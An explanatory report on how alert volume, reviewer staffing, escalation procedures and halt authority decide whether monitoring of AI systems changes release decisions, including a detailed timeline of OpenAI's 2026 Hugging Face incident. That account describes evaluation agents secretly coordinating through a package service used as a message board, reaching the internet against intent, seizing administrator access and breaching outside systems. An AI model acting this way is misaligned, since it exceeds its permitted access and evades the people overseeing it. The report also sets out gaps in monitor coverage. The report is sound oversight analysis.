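# How staffing, authority and incentives determine whether monitoring of AI systems changes release decisions

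## The path from a monitoring alert to a release decision

Deployment monitoring means looking for problems in how an AI system behaves during real use. Companies monitor the products they sell as well as internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own model, often before any public launch. A release decision is a choice to launch, hold, pause or roll back a model or an update, or to widen its release.

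Monitoring has everyday uses, such as finding bugs and banning abusive accounts, but it helps against serious failures mainly when its findings can change a release decision. For that to happen, someone has to read the alert, someone has to pass it on, and someone with the power to stop or delay the model has to find it convincing. A warning can get lost at any of these steps even when the monitoring software works as intended.

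The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government centre, surveyed monitoring practice in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026). The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants from companies, universities and federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six kinds, which check that the system still works, that the service stays up, that people can use and understand it, that it resists attack and misuse, that it complies with the law, and that its wider effects on society are good. Rao, Keller and colleagues found broad agreement that monitoring is necessary but little agreement on how to do it. Their evidence is qualitative. CAISI staff took notes on what anonymous participants told them in spring 2025 and did not measure how often an alert leads to action.

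### What monitoring collects

Most alerts come from automated classifiers, programs that sort text or actions into acceptable and suspect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which fast classifiers screen user inputs and model outputs during the conversation. Slower, more thorough classifiers then re-examine whatever the fast ones flag, and other programs periodically search stored logs for failures that the real-time checks missed.

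Companies also monitor the AI agents they use for internal work, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes separate AI models that later review transcripts of the agents' actions and flag suspicious ones for human reviewers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before the human response, ranging from probes on a model's internal activity to an automated investigation.

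Staff read samples of transcripts, usually ones that software has already flagged. Some users complain directly, and OpenAI has described using models to find failures from the way users react during a conversation, even when the users have not noticed a problem. Human reports matter more than the amount of automation might suggest. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, though these were faults in running services and the share may differ for dangerous behaviour by a model. The remaining source is the incident report, a written account of something that went wrong or nearly did. Public databases collect these reports from the press and volunteers, and OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses its own cases.

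In testing before launch, testers choose the inputs and run them in a controlled setting. Rao and colleagues give several reasons why the results may not carry over to real use: a model can respond differently to the same input, users do things that no tester thought of, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests. The timing also differs from that of monitoring, which matters a great deal for release decisions. Test results arrive before the model passes its release gate, a required check before launch. Monitoring evidence usually arrives when people are already using the model, so acting on it means taking something away from them, and the model keeps running by default if nobody makes a decision.

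### Which decisions it can change

Engineers plan some releases around monitoring from the start. In a canary release, they give the new version to a small share of users first. In a shadow release, they run it alongside the old version without letting its outputs take effect. *AI Application Operations* (2026) explains that in both cases the monitored figures determine whether engineers release the new version to more users or return to the old one.

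Other release decisions are unexpected. In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff limited access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, and monitoring found unwanted behaviour that pre-deployment tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of single actions. It then restored limited access. Here monitoring changed a decision, as it should, but the account is the company's own, and pausing a model that only some employees can use is presumably easier than withdrawing a product. Companies do sometimes withdraw products, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an over-flattering update to GPT-4o.

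Many responses to an alert do not involve a release decision. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends that the response grow with the severity of the risk, from extra logging, to pausing a task, asking a person to confirm it or blocking it, to isolating the system. Most alerts rightly get a mild response, but problems start when an alert that warrants one of the strongest responses gets a mild one too.

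### Five steps from alert to action

A warning has to pass through five steps before it changes a release. Software or a person has to detect the problem, and people then have to read the alert, escalate it, decide what to do and carry out the decision.

Monitoring software raises no alert if engineers haven't given it a classifier that covers the behaviour, or if they have set the threshold too high. Much of the industry may lack even basic monitoring. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) compared incidents from a public database, covering 2020 to 2026, with the duties in the European Union's AI Act, and found no evidence of the monitoring that the Act requires in 77.1% of the incidents. The figure probably overstates the neglect, since companies seldom publish their monitoring records and many of the incidents happened before the Act existed.

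Alerts are read by a safety team or by on-call staff (employees whose turn it is to answer urgent alerts during a shift). They first triage the alerts, deciding whether each one is real and how serious it is. Warnings get lost at this stage because there are so many. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that staff review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. AI agents often make a first pass, so the 50 are presumably among the more worrying cases rather than a random sample. A serious case may therefore have a much better chance than one in 2,000 of reaching a human reader, but we can't tell how much better from these two numbers alone.

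Escalation means passing a warning to people with more authority than those who first saw it. The reviewer might go to a manager or a safety lead, who might go to whoever controls the release. A warning stops at this stage when the reviewer does not know whom to tell or how serious a case must be to be worth reporting. One participant in the CAISI workshops said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

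In September 2026, OpenAI announced a written process for deciding whether to publish safety incidents, after models under evaluation had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that any employee may flag a suspected incident for review, and that employees who want an incident disclosed can go to senior leadership if reviewers overrule them. The deadlines are six business days for simple cases and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Deciding to publish an incident is separate from deciding to stop a model.

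A flag that is reviewed too late can be as useless as one that is never reviewed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators examine a developer's queues to see which flags reach the appropriate reviewers and whether they are reviewed soon enough to prevent harm.

The decision belongs to someone with halt authority, the recognised power to stop a launch, a training run or a running system without needing the agreement of those who want it to continue. In practice this is likely to be a senior executive, perhaps advised by a safety committee. That person may find the evidence too weak, or may have more to lose from a delay than from a failure. There may also be nobody with this authority. One workshop participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that escalation cannot end in an accountable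 decision if nobody can name who owns that decision. Alsayed (2026), who works in the AI assurance business, complains more broadly in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* that monitoring often stops at the report, with no procedure that ties a finding to a restriction on deployment.

Engineers and operations staff then carry the decision out. They usually use a runbook, which *AI Application Operations* describes as a guide, written in advance, that names who is responsible and explains how to assess the fault and roll back to an earlier version. At a company without one, a rollback may take days, or copies of the model may keep running in places nobody thought of. Some releases cannot be rolled back, because once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that define it, anyone can keep a copy. Another workshop participant described such models as "impossible to retract".

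### Multiplying the chances

A simple model shows how losses at the five steps add up. Take a real problem, one that ought to change a release decision. Let *d* be the chance that monitoring detects it, *r* the chance that staff read the alert, *e* the chance that they escalate it, *h* the chance that the decision-maker orders a halt, and *c* the chance that engineers carry the halt out. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance that the problem changes the decision is then the product:

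*P* = *d* × *r* × *e* × *h* × *c*

In an invented example, monitoring detects 90% of real problems. Staff read half of the alerts and escalate 60% of those they read. The decision-maker orders a halt in 40% of the escalated cases, and engineers always carry it out.

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.108

So about 11% of real problems change the release decision, in a company whose monitors catch nine out of ten.

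Suppose the company improves detection from 0.9 to 0.99. This removes nine tenths of the misses but raises the overall chance only to about 12%. Doubling the chance of a halt decision instead, from 0.4 to 0.8, would raise it to about 22%. The overall chance is proportional to each factor, and a factor already at 0.9 can increase by at most a ninth. The table gives the overall chance if one step worked perfectly and the others stayed as they were.

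| Step | Invented chance | Overall chance if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 0.9 | 12% |
| Read | 0.5 | 22% |
| Escalate | 0.6 | 18% |
| Decide for a halt | 0.4 | 27% |
| Carry out | 1.0 | 11% |

No company should want a decision-maker who halts everything. The 27% is a ceiling for problems that warrant a halt, and the model leaves out the cost of stopping for a false alarm, an alert about behaviour that turns out to be harmless.

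Companies publish information mostly about the first factor. They test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff construct to contain harmful actions a misbehaving agent might take. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts get through the later filters to a human reviewer. Outsiders can therefore form some idea of *d* but very little of *r*. GovAI recommends that companies also report how often reviewers escalate the synthetic attacks that reach them, which would give a rough measure of *e*.

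### Where the multiplication misleads

Multiplying the chances is mathematically correct because each one is conditional on the steps before it. The what-if exercise is weaker because it wrongly assumes that a company can change one factor without affecting the others.

A more sensitive monitor, for instance, usually raises more false alarms, which compete with real alerts for staff time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that raising the chance of detection from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles the number of alerts, while staff can read only as many as before and pick them at random. The chance that they read a given alert falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the overall chance nearly halves, from 11% to about 6%, despite the better detector. Sidhu and colleagues expect sensitivity and the burden of frequent alerts to become harder to balance as AI systems grow.

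In another respect, the model's estimate is too low, because it follows a single alert and a real problem may set off many. In the example, each alert has a 27% chance of reaching the decision-maker (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6). With five independent alerts, the chance that at least one arrives is about 79%. Repeated alerts do much less to change the decision if the same person applies the same standard every time. The overall chance of a changed decision is then about 32%, and more alerts cannot raise it above 40%.

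The most important dependence is probably the effect of past decisions on the people who read and report alerts. Staff who see their reports change nothing tend to stop making them. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine-learning systems, describes a similar effect called alert fatigue: when alerts repeatedly lead to no action, practitioners trust the monitoring less, and some teams ignore it or switch it off. That evidence concerns alerts that gave staff nothing useful to do, not sound warnings that managers turned down, so it supports the point only by analogy. If the analogy holds and a poor record of decisions lowers the chance of escalation from 0.6 to 0.3, the overall figure drops to about 5%. A few visible halts could also encourage staff to report more, in which case the 22% above understates what a company gains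 by changing how it decides. Managers would have trouble telling from the number of escalated warnings whether staff had given up, because the number would also be low if the model were behaving well.

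## Staff, computing power and money for reading alerts

If nobody reads its alerts, a monitor only keeps a record. Investigators can search the record after something has gone wrong, but by then it is usually too late for the alerts to delay the launch.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside contractors use these platforms to talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anthropic still had the raw conversations and later searched them with an AI model. Staff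 then read 62 conversations that the model had marked as high-risk and found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help. That is reassuring, but some of those conversations were almost a year old before anyone reviewed them.

More reviewers would not have helped in that case, because no alerts reached them. The more common problem is having too few people to read the alerts that arrive.

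### How many readers the alerts need

The number of readers a company needs depends mainly on false alarms, because harmless sessions vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Let *N* be the number of sessions a day and *k* the number that contain a real problem. As before, *d* is the chance that monitoring detects a real problem, and *f* is the chance that it flags a harmless session. The number of alerts a day is then:

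*A* = *d* × *k* + *f* × (*N* − *k*)

In an invented example, a company runs a million sessions a day, and 10 of them contain a real problem. Its monitor flags 95% of those sessions and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

0.95 × 10 + 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 9.5 + 1,000 ≈ 1,010

Of these 1,010 alerts, 9 or 10 are real. The monitor flags only one harmless session in a thousand, but more than 99% of its alerts are false alarms. If an alert takes 15 minutes to read, the day's alerts take about 250 hours. A reviewer who reads for six hours a day can check 24 alerts, so the company needs 42 reviewers on duty. If the agents also work at weekends and the reviewers don't, it has to employ about 59, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

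Ten reviewers can read 240 alerts a day, or about a quarter of the total. If they pick at random, they find about two real cases and leave seven in the queue. Even if the monitor flagged all 10 real problems, they would find only 2.4 a day instead of 2.3, whereas halving the false alarms would raise the figure to 4.5. For ten people to read every alert, the company would have to cut false alarms to about one in every 4,300 harmless sessions.

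As usage grows, the same number of reviewers catches a smaller share of the real problems. If sessions and real problems both double, ten reviewers still read 240 alerts and find about two real cases a day, but out of 20 instead of 10.

The figure of 15 minutes per alert is also invented, and it may be too low. A reviewer might judge a short chat in a minute, but may need an hour to follow what an agent did over many hours. At an hour per alert, the company would need 168 reviewers on duty. They would have to know enough about code and computer security to tell sabotage from a clumsy mistake, and the company also wants people with those skills to work on its research and products.

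Real queues can be larger than the invented one. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, as the previous section described, and staff review about 50. At 15 minutes each, reading all the flagged transcripts would take 25,000 hours a week, full-time work for more than 800 people. Reading 50 would take 12.5 hours, less than half of one reviewer's week. Serious cases presumably take much longer, but four people could read all 50 even at two hours each.

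### Ranking and automated triage

A company is unlikely to hire 800 people to read mostly false alarms, but a smaller team can read the most severe alerts first. Suppose the invented company's monitor scores each alert for severity, and 80% of the flagged real cases are among the 240 highest-scoring alerts. Ten reviewers who start with the highest scores would then find between seven and eight real cases a day.

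Automated triage cuts the workload further by having an AI model screen every alert and dismiss those it classifies as harmless. If it dismisses 90% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real cases, about 109 alerts remain, few enough for five people to read them all.

| Invented arrangement | Alerts left for people | Reviewers needed to read them all | Real cases that ten reviewers find per day |
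|---|---|---|---|
| Random reading | 1,010 | 42 | 2.3 |
| Random reading, half as many false alarms | 510 | 21 | 4.5 |
| Highest severity first | 1,010 | 42 | 7.6 |
| Automated triage | 109 | 5 | 8.6 |

On these figures, both methods are far better than random reading, and a company that reads alerts at random to avoid ranking them is wasting its reviewers' time. But ranking can miss a whole kind of failure that random reading would almost certainly catch if it happened often. Under random reading, every real alert has a 24% chance of being read, so if one kind of failure sets off 20 alerts, the chance that somebody reads at least one of them is over 99%. Under ranking, nobody reads the alerts for a kind of failure that the monitor always scores as minor, however many there are. New kinds of failure seem especially likely to get a wrong score, since the monitor hasn't been trained to score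 them.

A company can limit this risk by having reviewers also read a random sample of low-ranked alerts. In the example, if a failure sets off 20 low-ranked alerts, reviewers who read the top 200 and then 40 others at random have about a 64% chance of reading at least one of them. Those 40 random alerts take the place of 40 more suspicious ones. OpenAI says its checks on its monitoring system include audits of current internal traffic and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

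Another drawback of automated triage is that its mistakes are hard to see. In the example, it discards about one real case a day, and a reviewer with an empty queue has no reason to suspect it. The invented figures also hold only if the triage model's errors are independent of the monitor's. If engineers built both on similar models, the same misleading transcript may well fool both. This is why GovAI wants companies to report the share of synthetic attacks that reaches a human reviewer, and to make those attacks resemble real ones. A high score on crude attacks would give outsiders little information about the subtle cases that triage is most likely to dismiss.

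Companies also save effort earlier, by choosing which traffic to monitor. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), which comments on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company runs two monitors over its internal traffic at different sampling rates. One covers every output of a particular kind from common agent systems, while other traffic is only sampled. The blog reasonably describes these rates as the main finding about Anthropic's monitoring. If a monitor examines one session in ten, *d* for a problem confined to a single session cannot exceed 10%, however many staff the company has.

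### Alert fatigue

Reviewers may pay less attention to the last alert of the day than to the first, which the arithmetic so far does not take into account. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon wrote, in remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, that people tire of reading false or minor alerts and stop looking, and that "monitor fatigue is a real problem". No AI company has published measurements of this fatigue, so the best figures come from hospitals and laboratories.

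In hospitals, too, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew and colleagues, 2014) reports on 31 days of recordings from bedside monitors at 77 beds in five intensive care units. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but staff still heard 187 alarms per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms for irregular heartbeat and found that 88.8% were false. The share is even higher for the invented AI monitor, at 99%.

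Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, studied how 112 doctors and other primary care clinicians responded to software that reminded them of recommended treatments and tests. For each additional reminder during a visit, the clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient. The researchers did not find that clinicians with more work accepted fewer reminders, or that responses to a newly introduced alert declined over time. This suggests that uninformative messages were more of a problem than general tiredness. Ignoring a repeated reminder can be the right decision, so the results don't show how many important ones the clinicians missed.

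*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports a laboratory experiment that could measure misses because the experimenters knew the right answers. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Real cases also make up about 1% of the invented queue. If reviewers of AI transcripts missed 30% of them, the ten who read at random would recognise 1.6 a day instead of 2.3. Glancing at a picture is very different from spending 15 minutes on a transcript, so the figure may not carry over, but reviewers probably also miss a larger share of real cases when those cases are rare.

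Computer security is a closer comparison, since many of the people who review AI alerts also work in security. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed and interviewed analysts in security operations centres, the offices where companies watch their networks for intruders. The analysts complained that many alarms were technically correct but had an innocent explanation, such as a colleague doing legitimate maintenance. An AI agent that deletes a hundred files can set off the same kind of alarm. The reviewer cannot tell from the deletion alone whether it was legitimate and has to find out what the employee asked the agent to do, which is one reason to doubt that 15 minutes is enough.

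These studies support removing useless alerts over urging reviewers to concentrate. Grouping alerts that share a cause is an easy first step, since a single fault in one agent can set off hundreds of alerts. With fewer false alarms, reviewers read a larger share of the queue and probably pay more attention to what they read.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI published results from its monitoring of the AI agents that its staff use to write software. IT Brief UK reported that the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming, where a model deliberately pursues a hidden aim. About 1,000 conversations reached moderate severity, many of them from red-teaming, in which employees provoke bad behaviour on purpose. OpenAI's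 Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team reviewed them.

A thousand alerts in five months is six or seven a day. At 15 minutes each, they would take less than two hours a day to read, so OpenAI's reviewers could plausibly have read all of them. The alert rate was at most about one session in 10,000, a tenth or less of the false-alarm rate in the invented example. It is therefore feasible for people to read the more serious alerts even at a very large company, provided the monitor is selective enough.

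It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's monitor flagged the right interactions. A small number of alerts may mean that the agents behaved well, that the monitor missed things, or that OpenAI set the threshold for moderate severity rather high. OpenAI's main evidence was that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported independently, as well as others. GovAI considers this evidence weak, because employees may report only obvious misbehaviour. The monitor also reviewed interactions after they had happened. SecurityBrief New Zealand noted that a faster system could eventually check an agent's actions before they take effect.

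The March figures also covered only one kind of activity. OpenAI reported monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but four months later, models it was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in August that monitoring had focused on internal deployments of its most advanced models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error), and had not covered every training run or every use of a model with access to tools. Mowshowitz called the low level of monitoring before and during the break-in a "Total Failure". If OpenAI had reported coverage separately for each type of deployment, as GovAI recommends, the gap would have been visible in March.

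### The cost of computing power

OpenAI's expanded monitoring system covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released, it covers every use with tools. In August 2026, the company estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the agents being monitored, though it said the figure varies considerably by type of work.

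Having a large model carefully read everything would cost much more. Of OpenAI's automated layers, only the probes, which are small classifiers, run on every token (the short piece of text a model produces at each step). The more expensive investigators examine only suspicious cases. The system pages staff only for the most serious flags, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot clear a flag within 30 minutes.

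In another invented example, suppose that the small classifier adds 1% to the cost of a session and that a full investigation uses as much computing power as the session itself. Investigating every session would double the bill. If the classifier passes on one session in ten for investigation, the overhead is only 11%, and if it passes on one in five, the overhead is 21%. A more cautious threshold passes on more sessions, so it uses more computing power as well as more staff time.

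The 20% is a share of the computing power used for the monitored work. Outsiders can't convert it into a share of OpenAI's total computing power because the company did not disclose how much of that total it now monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the monitored work made up 10% of the total, monitoring would take the equivalent of 2% of the total. If it made up half, monitoring would take the equivalent of 10%.

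Monitors run on the same scarce chips as everything else. Suppose a research team has a fixed allowance of 120 units of computing power. If monitoring adds a 20% overhead, the team can spend only 100 units on its experiments, a sixth less than without monitoring. The company could give the team more chips, but it would have to buy them or take them from another team, from training or from the service it sells. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers, so research budgets or investors have to bear it. The Next Web points out that OpenAI does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030 and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine but said that market pressure would partly determine how long it lasted.

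Monitoring can also slow a company's own work if it has too few reviewers. After incidents of its own, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models train, for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says most of this training has resumed with a new classifier, but some high-risk environments will stay paused until someone has reviewed them by hand. A shortage of reviewers would ordinarily leave warnings unread, but here it delays training, which gives managers who want the training to continue a reason to pay for more reviewers.

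### The Superalignment pledge and later changes

When OpenAI announced the 20% monitoring figure, roon joked, "superalignment achieved", referring to a pledge from July 2023. That month, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point, to be used over four years.

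OpenAI's pledge did not specify how much computing power the team would get in any one year, and it tied the amount to what the company had in mid-2023. If the company's computing power later grew tenfold, the pledge would amount to only 2% of the new total.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Later that month Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

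In October 2024, OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness group, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for human-level AI. In February 2026 it broke up its Mission Alignment team of about seven people and gave them other roles. It described this as routine reorganisation. By August, Axios had reported the departures of OpenAI's head of ethics and several senior alignment staff, according to The Next Web.

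None of these teams existed mainly to read alerts, so their history is only indirect evidence about monitoring. Some of the work presumably continued elsewhere in the company. The history does show that a public promise of resources can go unmet without any announcement, because the company never reported how much the team was receiving.

In 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and to the new monitoring systems, but he gave no amount. The commitment still looks sturdier than the arrangement in 2023, when the Superalignment team had to ask for its chips and leaders could refuse each request without stopping any other work. OpenAI now requires monitoring as a condition of running certain work, so the computing power for monitoring should grow automatically with that work. Managers could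 still weaken the requirement or grant exceptions, but they would have to decide to do so.

If OpenAI doubles the number of its agents, its monitors use roughly twice as much computing power, but the number of human reviewers stays the same until someone approves new positions.

### What companies publish about staff and budgets

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to publish how many people review alerts from their AI systems, or what they spend on it. OpenAI names the teams that do this work but does not give their size. GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about this kind of after-the-fact monitoring of internal agents.

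The few headcounts that exist are for safety research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that, by his estimate, about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of human-level AI there remained. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) reported in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that their teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024, but gave no totals. The only source for xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, is an outside opinion from Mowshowitz, who writes that SpaceX has no safety team.

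Companies can publish their safety staffing and spending, as Meta has done for its social networks. In 2021 it announced that 40,000 people worked on safety and security there and that it had spent more than $13 billion on this work since 2016. Those totals combine many kinds of activity and don't cover AI agents, but they give outsiders an idea of the scale.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the independent evaluation organisation METR received non-public details from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about how they use and monitor AI internally. xAI did not take part. The companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR says it tried not to invite comparisons between them on safety. Readers of the public report therefore can't tell which of the four has enough staff to read its alerts.

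Headcount alone would not settle that question either, since 20 reviewers could easily handle six alerts a day but not 100,000 a week. Outsiders would also need to know the number of alerts, the share that people read and the usual delay before they read them. GovAI asks companies to publish the time between a simulated attack and its detection, which would provide part of this information. Companies that run a review queue probably have most of these numbers already.

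## Passing a warning upward and stopping work at once

A reviewer who reads a serious alert usually sees only one transcript or one burst of network traffic. Someone in another team may know that the same agents did something similar a month earlier, and someone else may have the authority to stop the run. Escalation has to get the alert to both of them before the damage happens, which can mean within hours when AI agents are involved.

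### Severity levels, paging and time limits

Technology companies commonly handle urgent faults with written severity levels. For each level, a procedure sets out whom to contact, how fast they have to respond and who may stop the system. Whoever receives an alert then only has to pick the level, and doesn't have to work out at three in the morning whether the problem justifies waking an executive. An AI company's levels might look like this invented example:

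| Level | Example | Whom staff contact | Time limit | Who may pause the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | An agent ignores a minor instruction | Nobody, but they log it | Weekly review | The researcher who owns the run |
| Moderate | An agent keeps trying to open a blocked website | The safety team, by message | Next working day | The owner or a safety lead |
| High | An agent gets round a restriction but stays inside the company's network | On-call safety and security staff, by page | Two hours | Any on-call responder |
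| Critical | An agent reaches another company's systems | Safety, security and research teams, by page, and an executive | 30 minutes | Any on-call responder, or software if nobody answers |

A page is a message that sounds on someone's phone at any hour until they acknowledge it. If they don't acknowledge it within a few minutes, the software usually pages the next person on the list.

Staff should choose the level by how much harm the problem would do if it were real, because at first nobody knows whether it is. If they wait for proof before calling it critical, they will investigate it at the slower pace of a lower level.

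Pausing a run takes much less knowledge than restarting it safely, which requires understanding what went wrong. Staff can also usually resume a paused run with little lost. A sensible procedure therefore lets many people pause a run but only a few approve a restart.

Severity levels work best for familiar faults. If a website goes down, everyone can see that customers are affected, but it is harder to assign a level when one AI agent leaves a note for another. Security staff might see harmless use of a shared folder, while alignment researchers might see agents evading their isolation. After its 2026 incident, OpenAI concluded that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". A problem that fits no category may have no severity level and no designated contact person.

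### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without open internet access. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI said staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the attack.

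The first sign appeared during training, weeks before the evaluation. On 12 May, an agent left a message in an internal service that supplied software packages, asking other agents for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. According to OpenAI, around that time "an internal team observed an agent engage in message board activity" and saw instances of disallowed internet access.

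This team knew that agents were communicating and going online against OpenAI's intentions. It seems to have lacked a route to the people who could act, or a rule requiring it to use one. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or describe what it did next, so it may have reported the behaviour to someone who did not follow up. Either way, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the board almost six weeks later.

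On 27 June a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones are open. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package service as a message board and a route into the network. The monitoring had worked, but OpenAI wrote that on-call staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required".

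This decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. The responders may well have taken the port sweep for normal test behaviour, because ExploitGym asks agents to hack and port sweeps are an ordinary part of hacking. They probably also did not know that agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before, since OpenAI's account first mentions responders finding evidence of this on 5 July. Even so, they had established that agents were using the service in a way that OpenAI never intended. A rule requiring a pause after such a finding, or at least a call to someone more senior, would have meant that the responders did not have to make this decision themselves.

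It is less clear whether the on-call staff lacked authority. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says they "determined" that the evaluation could go on, whereas OpenAI's own word is "advised". People normally advise someone else who decides, but OpenAI names no such person. The remedy depends on whether the staff could have stopped the run themselves. If they could, they made a mistaken judgement. If they could only recommend a stop, responsibility for the decision was split between them and whoever ran the evaluation.

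The agents' heavy use of the package service made it crash late on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, responders opened a security incident, and this time they discovered the administrator access. They took the service offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness the agents had used. They rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI told the service's developer about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

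Here the responders had the authority to act and did so within a day, but they lacked knowledge that colleagues already had. OpenAI wrote that the existence of the board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The failure to pass on the June finding is harder to excuse than the failure in May, because a separate research team might not have known whom to tell, but the on-call responders of 27 June presumably belonged to the same part of the company as those leaders. Those responders had linked the sweep to the board only eight days before the new incident.

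The leaders therefore treated the problem as a break-in through a particular flaw, and fixed that flaw. If they had known about the message board, they might have asked why agents in separate tests were working together and whether the agents would do it again. OpenAI seems not to have required anyone to answer such questions before the evaluations restarted. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

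The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's account includes no warnings from those days, and the company was not running its monitors for agents' written reasoning on these evaluations. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI got in touch "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer" to ask whether its own data had been affected. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack.

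On 19 July the cybersecurity tool flagged unusual activity involving the package service's credentials, and OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs the same day. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI then knew its agents were probably the attackers and said so publicly on 21 July.

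Between 17 and 20 July, some OpenAI staff knew that the company's agents had been getting onto the internet, and others knew that an unidentified intruder had attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not connect the two. A shared log of odd agent behaviour might have led someone to check OpenAI's own evaluations on 17 July. The delay also hurt OpenAI, because on 19 July agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters.

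Stopping everything took longer still. On 20 July OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models most responsible. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family that was still running. OpenAI has since been building tools that let responders halt evaluations across the company by type of agent, work or test, which suggests that in July responders had to track down at least some evaluations one by one.

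### Whether an earlier stop would have prevented it

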